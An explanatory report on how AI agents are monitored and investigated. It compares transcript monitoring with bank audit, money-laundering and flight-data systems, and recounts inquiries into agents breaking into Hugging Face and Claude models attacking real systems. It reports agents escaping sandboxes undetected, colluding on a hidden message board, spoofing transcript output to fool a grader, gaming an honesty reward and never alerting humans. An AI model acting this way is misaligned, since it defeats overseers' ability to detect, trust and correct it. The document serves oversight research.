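Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, weakens the evidence behind a release decision. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass and then misbehave in real use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

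A model may consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic has tried to measure how often this awareness affects behaviour, using tools that read signals inside the model as well as its text. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found that test awareness influenced a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, against 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or by how much. A model might refuse a harmful request because it suspects a test, or comply with one because the situation seems unreal, and both would count towards the 43 per cent.

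Anthropic had done more to measure the effect in Mythos Preview. Researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness and compared the model's behaviour with and without them. Suppressing the signals made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, but its tendencies towards deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The April update cautions that this method might not reveal every kind of misbehaviour that a model shows only in real situations.

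Monitoring a model's real work avoids much of the risk of being misled by tests, and Anthropic treats it as its main protection against that risk. In one exercise, the company deliberately trained a model to misbehave in circumstances that its pre-release audit did not reproduce. The audit failed to detect the model, but monitoring detected the misbehaviour. However, ordinary work contains fewer extreme situations than a well-designed test, so monitoring might miss a model that misbehaves only in a crisis.

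Models can also mistake reality for a test. In the four break-ins, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was attacking real systems. Anthropic later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so its mistaken belief can't fully explain what it did.

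### Reasoning that reveals less

Many monitors depend on models writing out their plans. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

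*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports the institute's main figures. Researchers measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. Maths problems are only a stand-in for the planning that worries evaluators, but a model that can do more thinking without writing it down can leave less for a monitor to read.

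The researchers also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than older ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the result shows that they can omit content but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

A monitor can check a model's actions instead of its reasoning, but this is not a complete substitute. In another experiment, the institute asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. A newer model, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32 per cent.

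The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. It escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

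Companies can avoid training methods that may teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic, for example, tries not to reward or penalise what its models write in their chain of thought. In spring 2026 it discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. It traced the fault to several misconfigurations and added technical safeguards against it when it rebuilt the system.

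## Continuous monitoring in finance and aviation

Telephone companies, banks and airlines were searching their routine records for signs of trouble decades before AI companies began scanning transcripts. They had to make the same decisions about where to set the threshold for an alarm, who should review alarms and how to respond to real ones. No AI company is known to have modelled its transcript monitors on these systems, but the founders of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, pointed to aviation's incident records as an example to follow.

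### Continuous auditing at AT&T

Internal auditors traditionally tested a computer system about once a year, using a few days of its data. In the late 1980s, AT&T Bell Laboratories began building software to repeat such tests every day. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018, a reprint of their 1991 paper) describes the result, the Continuous Process Auditing System (CPAS). *CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) gives a later and franker account of how it worked.

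CPAS used the regular reports that AT&T's mainframes already produced for managers. The only change to the mainframe software was an instruction to send an extra copy to the auditors' computer, which kept the raw reports and copied selected figures into a database. Vasarhelyi calls this approach *measurement*. He uses *monitoring* for putting audit code inside the system itself, where it could interrupt a process but might also slow it down. AI companies face much the same choice between offline and blocking monitors.

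The selected figures, called *metrics*, included the number of bills due, the number held back because of serious errors, and the total amount billed in a billing system. The software compared each metric with a standard, then checked whether the metrics agreed with one another. For example, the amount billed should equal the value of the invoices received, minus those that failed a check, adjusted for any change in the invoices held over. If the two amounts differ, an error has occurred between one step and the next.

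Vasarhelyi extends this idea to a whole chain of steps, using an invented system for billing long-distance calls. Call records arrive on tapes. On average, 2.3 tapes make one dataset, a dataset holds 130,000 calls, a call costs 71 cents, and 47 per cent of customers get a 25 per cent discount. The expected billing from one tape is

130,000 / 2.3 × $0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) ≈ $35,400

An auditor who knows how many tapes arrived can therefore predict roughly how much the company should bill, without reading any call records. But in Vasarhelyi's example of a fairly stable process, the number of tapes per dataset varies from 1.8 to 2.8, which alone moves the expected billing from about $45,300 down to $29,100. An alert threshold wide enough to allow for this variation would miss a 10 per cent loss, and a much narrower one would raise alarms on ordinary days.

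Transcripts allow a few checks of this kind. The number of emails in an agent's log should match the number recorded at the mail gateway, and every tool call should have a result. But no equation relates the length of a transcript to the amount of deception in it, so evaluators need judges and rubrics for most of what they want to find.

Vasarhelyi recommends four levels of alarm. The lowest covers faults in the auditing system itself. The next goes to the managers who run the operation, the third calls in an auditor for an "exception audit", and the highest warns senior management of a crisis. The auditor can leave the audited system alone until there is an alarm to respond to, then start from a flowchart of the whole system and open more detailed charts until the faulty step appears.

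Each level therefore has an audience, which Anthropic's April 2026 description of its own process does not specify. An alarm at the lowest level, for a monitor that has gone quiet, might also have shown Anthropic much sooner that the misuse filter on vendors' traffic was off.

There is little evidence that CPAS improved auditing. AT&T tried the prototype on two very large financial systems, but Vasarhelyi does not report how many errors it found or missed, or how much money it saved. He believes it allowed a deeper and more reliable audit at a higher start-up cost. He also admits that there was "very little validation of the rules", and that most organisations probably lacked the data to set good thresholds. Some auditors disliked the idea of a continuous audit.

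Alarms can also overwhelm the people who receive them. *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2006) describes a later pilot at Siemens and identifies preventing "alarm floods" as a critical task. Its solution was to arrange the alarms in a hierarchy and send each to the person whose role it concerned.

Vasarhelyi also warns that when a company automates its invoices, it may remove the supervisor who used to sign them off and lose the "sniff test", the ability to notice something odd that nobody had written a rule for. The same problem applies to transcripts, and evaluators who read a random sample of unflagged ones keep some of that ability.

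### What money-laundering alerts lead to

Unlike billing errors, criminal transfers of money are deliberately hidden. Banks use software that compares customers' transactions with patterns linked to crime and raises an alert when one matches. An investigator at the bank then discards the alert, asks for more checks on the customer, or files a suspicious activity report with a government financial intelligence unit. The unit passes information to police and prosecutors.

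According to a paper published by Swift, the bank messaging network, about 70 to 95 per cent of alerts are false positives and 2 to 10 per cent become reports, though the paper warns that such data are hard to collate. Columbia SIPA's *Detecting Financial Crimes* gives an average false-positive rate of 90 to 95 per cent, but takes the figure from another source, so it adds little independent support.

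Banks use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that turn out to be wrong, so these percentages sound worse than they are to readers used to scanner statistics. They correspond to a precision of 5 to 30 per cent, which is poor but normal in a search for something rare. If only 50 in every million transactions involved laundering, software that caught them all and flagged one clean transaction in a thousand would still be wrong in 95 per cent of its alerts. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because a "false" alert is usually just one that an investigator decided to drop.

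*Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 banks, has the best-documented figures for the United States on what happens after an alert. In 2017 the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held across all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 would have led to an inquiry.

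That calculation is rough, since one report can cover several alerts and a median is not an overall average. It probably also understates how useful the reports were, because investigators can read them in a government database without contacting the bank. The survey comes from an industry group whose members employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on compliance with these rules, so they have an interest in showing that much of the effort is wasted.

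Swiss figures show how a single ratio can mislead. Switzerland's money-laundering reporting office, MROS, received 21,087 reports in 2025 and sent 1,375 cases to prosecutors, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Dividing the second number by the first would not give the share of reports that reached prosecutors, because a case can combine several reports from different years. By the end of 2025, 4,414 of that year's reports, or 21 per cent, had contributed to a case, but 3,500 of those went into just four cases. Excluding the reports in those four cases, the share is about 5 per cent, though some of the other reports may still reach prosecutors in later cases.

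The Swiss figures also show that software is only one source of suspicion. Banks and other firms cited transaction monitoring in 28.1 per cent of their reports and information from third parties in 29.2 per cent. For suspected terrorist financing, they cited media reports more often than monitoring. Similarly, staff at Anthropic discovered at least two incidents without an alert from a monitor.

Reports to Germany's financial intelligence unit rose by about 41 per cent in 2025 to 374,693, while the analyses it passed on fell by 24 per cent to 67,024. PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026), a law blog's account of the official figures, says that prosecutors sent back 41,743 notices about the outcome of proceedings. Only 1,669 concerned a judgment, penalty order, court decision or indictment, and about 96 per cent concerned dropped proceedings. The unit says that a dropped money-laundering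 case isn't necessarily a failure, because police often use the same information to investigate the underlying crime. PayTechLaw points out that the unit's report has no solid data on how often this leads to a successful prosecution.

*FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) reports that more than 87 per cent of the investigations that US tax-crime investigators recommended for prosecution over two years had a related bank filing. This suggests that at least some of the reports are used. However, financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports and 20.5 million reports of large cash transactions in fiscal 2024, so a suspect might well have one on file by chance. The figure doesn't measure how many investigations began with a filing or would have failed without one.

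The US government has not collected the data needed to settle this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether the reports were useful, so banks get little feedback. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found no comprehensive government-wide data on the outcomes of money-laundering investigations. Surveys of the agencies that use the reports had response rates of 2 to 10 per cent. GAO's recommendation to produce better outcome data is still open, and in 2025 the Justice Department closed the task-force organisation that had been building a database for this.

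None of these figures measures deterrence either. Monitoring may keep some criminals out of banks, and an alert system would have no record of them. Because the law requires monitoring throughout the banking system, researchers have no similar unmonitored banks to use as a comparison.

In April 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that receives the reports, proposed judging banks' programmes by their effectiveness. FinCEN (2026) acknowledges that the existing rules set no standard for this. In FinCEN's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had made banks measure success "by the volume of paperwork". The change was still a proposal in late October, when *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

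AI companies could repeat this mistake by reporting how many transcripts they scanned or how many flags they raised. They are better placed than banks to avoid it because they usually have a record of the whole run and can often find out for themselves whether a flagged action did any damage. A bank sees only its own part of a chain of payments and rarely learns the outcome.

### Flight data monitoring

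Modern airliners record hundreds of measurements throughout every flight, including height, speed, engine power and control positions. *Flight data monitoring* is the routine analysis of these recordings from ordinary flights, to find risky flying before it causes an accident. In the United States it is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). International standards require it for airliners with a maximum take-off weight above 27 tonnes, but the US programme is voluntary for airlines.

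Suppose an airline decides that its aircraft should descend no faster than 1,000 feet per minute when they are coming in to land and are within 1,000 feet of the ground. After one flight, the airline's software finds that the aircraft descended at 1,400 feet per minute for eight seconds, and records an event. An analyst then checks whether the event is real, because height measured by radio can drop suddenly when the ground below rises. The analyst compares it with the height measured by air pressure, which confirms that the aircraft was descending too fast.

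The analyst doesn't know who was flying, so a *gatekeeper*, often a pilot chosen by the pilots' union, looks up the crew and calls them in confidence. The crew explain that air traffic control kept them high until late in the approach, which left them too little distance to descend normally. If other crews have had the same trouble at that airport, the airline can warn pilots about it, practise the approach in its simulators, or ask air traffic control to change the procedure. The airline then checks whether the number of events falls.

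Under US rules, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally can't use data from an approved Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programme to punish the airline or its crew, except in cases of crime or deliberate wrongdoing.

Transcript monitoring has a counterpart for each step, but most of them are weaker:

| Step | Flight data | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The same measurements on every flight | Text and tool calls, some of which a scaffold may drop or summarise |
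| Trigger | A number above a limit | Usually a language model's reading of a rubric |
| Validation | An analyst rules out faulty readings | A reviewer rules out misreadings and unclear test rules |
| Explanation | The crew's account, given in confidence | The model's reasoning or later answers, which often leave out the cheating |
| Correction | Training and changed procedures | Repaired tests, tighter access or retraining |

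The explanation step differs most. A pilot can supply facts that the recorder never captured, such as what the controller said, and has little to lose by being honest. A model's account of its own run may add nothing reliable to the transcript. The person who designed the test or gave the agent its task is often a better source of missing context, but may also be responsible for the unclear instruction that caused the problem.

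The usual evidence that flight data monitoring works is a before-and-after comparison within one airline. The airline finds too many events of some kind, changes its training, and sees the number fall. This is a weak way to measure the training's effect. Suppose an airline has 12 fast descents in one quarter, retrains its pilots, and has 6 in the next quarter over the same number of flights. Even if the underlying rate stayed the same, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. The airline also chose to act after a bad quarter, which is likely to be followed by a better one anyway.

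A longer series of figures or a comparison with similar airports where the airline changed nothing would be much more convincing. Either could show whether retraining had reduced fast descents, but not whether it had reduced accidents. If fatal accidents happen once in every five million flights, an airline with 200,000 flights a year would expect one in 25 years, which is far too few to compare. Accident rates across the industry have fallen considerably since airlines adopted flight data monitoring, but aircraft, cockpit warning systems and training improved over the same period. Monitoring probably contributed, because it finds real hazards and leads to sensible fixes, but these comparisons can't show how much.

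### Confidential reports from pilots

Aviation relies on voluntary reports for problems a recorder can't register, such as a confusing chart or a misunderstanding that somebody caught in time. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics in the United States. NASA has run it since 1976 with FAA funding.

The system grew out of a crash that an earlier warning might have prevented. In December 1974 an airliner hit a hill near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction and a chart and descended too early. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

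The FAA first set up its own reporting programme. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA's staff may call the reporter for more detail, then remove names and other identifying information before adding the report to a public database. They report urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can correct them.

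People who file reports also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. It gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

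Confidentiality protects the reporter from colleagues and employers as well as the regulator, while immunity is useful mainly if the FAA learns about the event in some other way. The switch from the FAA to NASA suggests that it also matters who receives the reports, though a single change is weak evidence.

ASRS has helped people find and correct particular hazards, such as misleading charts and confusing runway markings, but it can't show whether flying has become safer overall. NASA warns that the number of reports doesn't indicate how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. A rise may mean that there were more mistakes, that pilots trusted the system more, or that more of them wanted the immunity. Some pilots file after any possible violation as a precaution.

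AI companies such as Anthropic also rely on staff reports, which works for people who are comfortable telling their own managers. A neutral body that took confidential reports from every AI company could help people who aren't. It could also pass warnings from one company to another, which was missing in 1974. It would have helped less with the unauthorised messages between OpenAI's agents, because a team had already seen the problem and the failure was in escalating it.

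Rewarding self-reporting is harder to apply to the models themselves. A company might reward a model for reporting its mistakes, much as the FAA rewards pilots, but Mythos Preview learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. A model that reports too much makes the important reports harder to find, whereas a pilot who does so mostly wastes NASA's time.

### Subjects that adapt to the monitor

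Aviation has several advantages that transcript monitoring lacks. Many of the limits used in flight monitoring come from physics and flight testing, and measurements such as descent rate in feet per minute stay comparable from year to year, whereas deception has no unit of measurement. Airliners of one type also stay in service for decades, which gives an airline time to refine its thresholds, while AI companies may replace a model within months.

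An aircraft also doesn't react to being recorded. Its pilots might, but a pilot who descends more gently to avoid setting off an event is doing what the airline wants.

Fraud is the closer comparison for AI. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split a larger sum into smaller deposits, a practice called *structuring*. In the Bank Policy Institute survey, structuring accounted for 18 per cent of alerts at the banks that sorted them by type. Vasarhelyi describes a similar case, a manager who may approve purchases up to $1,000 and splits a larger one into parts. Auditors can look for the splitting in both cases, but people who know that will try something else.

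The pilot and the customer both stay under a limit, but only the pilot reduces the danger by doing so. A fast descent is itself dangerous, while $10,000 in cash is only a sign of possible laundering, which the customer can continue below the limit. Transcript monitors can likewise target a dangerous act or only a sign of one. An alarm on any connection from the test environment to the internet is close to the first kind, provided it covers every route out, because a model that avoids triggering it has stayed inside. An alarm on suspicious phrases in a model's reasoning is like the cash limit, because a model can drop the phrases and carry on with the plan.

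Models can adapt to monitoring in two ways. A model that knows about a monitor can try to avoid it during a run, as UK AISI asked models to do in its sandbox experiments. Training can also reward behaviour that escapes detection, even if the model never plans to evade the monitor. Anthropic modified the monitor it used in higher-risk training for this reason. A related US law forbids banks to tell customers that they have filed a report about them. An AI company likewise has good reason to be careful about which warnings it feeds back into training, but it still needs to correct the behaviour, whereas a bank can close the account.

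Unlike a bank, an AI company can put the same model back into the same situation, change one detail and see what it does. Anthropic did this when it edited a transcript to make clear that Claude was attacking a real system. A company can also test whether a model behaves differently when told that nobody is monitoring it, although the result may be misleading if the model recognises the test.

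## How incidents are investigated from transcripts

An investigation starts from a known problem, such as a break-in, and traces how and why it happened, while a monitor searches for problems that nobody has noticed yet. Airlines separate these jobs, using flight data monitoring for ordinary flights and accident investigators for crashes.

Investigators of AI incidents first decide which events, dates and questions they will cover. They preserve the records before they are routinely deleted or an agent changes them. They then rebuild the timeline, read a sample of the transcripts and search the rest. Next, they test rival explanations. For example, an agent that broke a rule may have ignored it, misread it, or lost it when the scaffold shortened the conversation. Rerunning the task with the rule restated can help tell these apart. Investigators also compare the transcripts with records that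 somebody else kept before publishing their findings.

The most detailed public example is the inquiry into the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden text. Many agents got out of the test environment, and some broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis, and OpenAI published its own 37-page technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covers both.

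### Three investigators and six days

Two METR staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

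OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records it supplied began on 7 July. The agreement excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training and their later breach of OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident and its plans to prevent another.

The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could ask for records but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This was a reasonable precaution, but it left the investigators without the best piece of evidence. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either.

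### How the evidence arrived

The agents had communicated through an improvised message board on a server meant only to supply them with software packages. The investigators began their first visit with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the board. Late in that visit, OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and a full copy of the board, which had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

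On the second visit, the investigators measured how much they were missing. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

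For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI had picked the earlier transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but it found the new ones with a simple text search for any agent that had used the board, a rule the investigators could assess. The investigators tried to trace another 100 messages. They found the exact action that wrote 93 and the probable author of six, and could not trace one.

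From this, METR and Redwood concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Many transcripts had gaps, so they put the share of activity they could read at a bit over 90 per cent. Finding 93 exact matches in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true figure of about 86 to 97 per cent. The check also measures only coverage of the board, so both the text search and the sample would have missed any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

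OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the server and might have been able to change old entries. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but found no successful attempt, and thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the copy in a way that mattered. A regularly updated hash chain, with the latest hash stored elsewhere, could have let them check whether old entries had been changed.

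The investigators had even fewer records from before 6 July, when OpenAI moved to a fresh installation of the server, which cleared the messages agents had left. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the move. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical step.

### Rebuilding the timeline

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the time, for instance by checking its computer's clock, and estimated the other times from these. If an agent saw 10:00 at message 200 and 10:30 at message 260, they would place message 220 at 10:10. The estimate is inaccurate when one command takes up most of the half-hour.

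The method was tested by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours out. But the known times tended to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without one.

The two reports published on 26 August can also be checked against each other, since METR and Redwood had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand. METR and Redwood put the first successful theft of data from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 on 11 July, and OpenAI puts it at 04:38. METR and Redwood say an agent first ran its own commands there at about 16:00, and OpenAI says 16:07.

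The reports give different start times for the main message board. OpenAI dates the first message to 16:01 on 8 July, while METR and Redwood date it to about 23:00. METR and Redwood also describe an agent discovering that it could write entries on the server, then waiting about seven hours before using one to ask for help. OpenAI may have counted a test entry as a message. The difference is small, but it affects any claim about how quickly OpenAI could have noticed the board.

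Hugging Face's records were more independent because OpenAI did not keep them. By late July, Hugging Face, the victim, had published a 23-page account, while OpenAI had disclosed far less (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

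The companies also compared records to confirm that they were looking at the same event. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its systems were broken into, and had found the name of OpenAI's package server in its evidence. METR and Redwood relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack, and used the transcripts mainly to study what the agents were trying to do.

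### Transcripts with false entries

The agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text without using the intended flaw. After reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would review their transcripts and fail them for this, so they spent most of their effort trying to fool that check. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so as far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have submitted the text and passed.

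The agents therefore looked for ways to make a transcript show something that had not happened. METR and Redwood found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, in which an agent had succeeded at least once. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small, obvious trials like this one. Agents also tried to edit their transcripts later, but the investigators found no case where that worked.

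Seven per cent is a minimum, because the search that found the 96 cases missed several that the investigators already knew about, and a skilful falsification would be harder to find than a crude trial. The investigators argue that they would probably have seen some of the intermediate stages that agents would have passed through between crude trials and an undetectable method. This argument is sensible, but it depends on a search that had already missed cruder examples.

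OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with 96 false entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may mean that no agent changed a log after the system had written it, which would fit what the investigators found. But a monitor reading one of those transcripts would have seen a false result, because the agents had interfered with the tool before it returned its output, and the log accurately recorded that output. A hash chain would not have detected this, but a separate record of what the computer did might have. METR later argued, in a post of 6 October, that companies should protect the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

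The investigators learned of the successful falsifications only on their third visit. On their first, they had searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs of deception. If 7 per cent of the transcripts contained a false entry, a random sample of 10 would have included none of them about half the time, and a sample of 30 about one time in ten. Even if a sample had included a false entry, investigators looking for deception in general might not have recognised it.

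### Reading with the help of an implicated model

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if each had only one million, a person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. The investigators had agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents searched the whole set for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked what they could.

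GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. METR and Redwood say they could not rule out that it lied in its analysis, and that reading about agents colluding might have encouraged it to collude too. They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught them.

The investigators found ordinary mistakes in the analysis agents' work. One agent left out a large amount of data from a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents were also too lenient about the behaviour they reviewed. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested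 that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

This kind of bias affects some findings more than others. A count of agents that used the board is fairly safe because a text search can confirm it. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much weaker, because a reader that makes excuses for other agents would produce the same result. Before relying on that finding, an investigator would want to test the reader on planted examples of deception, as with any other scanner.

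### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions from Hugging Face, but METR and Redwood reached a different conclusion. They had analysis agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Access to the scorer or information about it was cited by 97 agents, and solutions or other agents' records by 89. In this analysis, the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

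The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they thought the two motives often blurred together. The gap is wide enough that a fair number of random mistakes would not erase it, but a consistent bias in the model that did the labelling might. If agents wanted the solutions, hiding them better might have prevented the attack, but if they wanted to know how the scorer worked, explaining it clearly might have done more.

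The transcripts count against another possible explanation, that the agents thought they had permission because the test told them to hack something. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and the investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was allowed, though they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

The test probably did contribute in another way. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of them may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Hard tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. An investigator could separate the two effects by running the research model on solvable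 tasks with equally large budgets, but METR and Redwood could not run the model.

OpenAI reports from a related experiment that a model's tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has the instructions and scaffold that OpenAI gives its customers' agents. The result is preliminary, and the outsiders' job did not include checking claims in OpenAI's report.

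Besides the motive and the false entries, the outsiders' report showed how widely the agents had cooperated. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents considered alerting a human in only a few transcripts, and none did.

Much remained uncertain even within the agreed dates. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspected that something outside the agents had shut them down, but they never learned why it happened. They did not study what most agents submitted at the end of their runs, so they could not say whether the effort had helped any agent pass.

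### Objections to the inquiry

Several readers on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. They praised the investigators but objected to the terms they had worked under.

The most serious complaint is about the investigation's scope. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and OpenAI says the agents that set up the July board came from a model it had trained while an earlier one was running. Its analysis found that serious unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the model's training runs. The behaviour therefore most likely originated in a period that the outside investigators could not examine, and the public has only OpenAI's account of what happened then. One critic said the investigators should have demanded those records and withdrawn if OpenAI refused. The reply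 was that root causes were outside the scope, as stated in the report.

That reply is accurate but does not answer whether they should have accepted the scope. They had some bargaining power because OpenAI had already announced that METR would take part. But if they had refused, nobody outside the companies would have read the transcripts, and the false entries might never have become public.

Another commenter, addressing the shortage of time, pointed out that OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and then invited the investigators back twice. METR and Redwood say the return visits greatly improved the report. They also say that after the first visit they had offered to publish sooner with less data if they could describe the gaps, and that OpenAI at first preferred this.

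Critics also called it unacceptable to let an implicated model read the evidence. The investigators answer that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI help, and they list the risk among their limitations. Their answer justifies using a model, but not necessarily the implicated one. A commenter noted that the report doesn't make clear whether they could have used another company's model or an openly available one. Having a second company's model repeat even a few of the searches would have been a useful check.

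One commenter went further and denied that the report was independent at all, because OpenAI could remove non-public information from it. OpenAI limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. They say the report discloses any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that they made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to keep companies willing to invite outsiders, though they stand by their findings. The report includes findings that were embarrassing to OpenAI, which is some evidence against heavy censorship.

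### Anthropic's assessment of its own incidents

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four break-ins by Claude models had almost the opposite strengths. Because the company investigated itself, it had all its own records and could run the models involved. This let it test a rival explanation directly, by editing a transcript to see whether Claude's belief that it was in a simulation explained the attacks. METR and Redwood could not run a similar test on OpenAI's research model.

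The weakness of Anthropic's account is that readers have to trust the company's choice of transcripts, its edits and its interpretation of the results. A second reader is most needed for findings like its conclusion that the models had not tried to hide what they did, because the analysis agents at OpenAI easily excused deception.

Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate the incidents. While preparing records for METR, Anthropic's staff discovered the January break-in. METR's list of publications, which runs to 5 November, does not include a report on the four break-ins.

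### A proposal for routine investigations

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log every incident in which an agent acts against its developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents across Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

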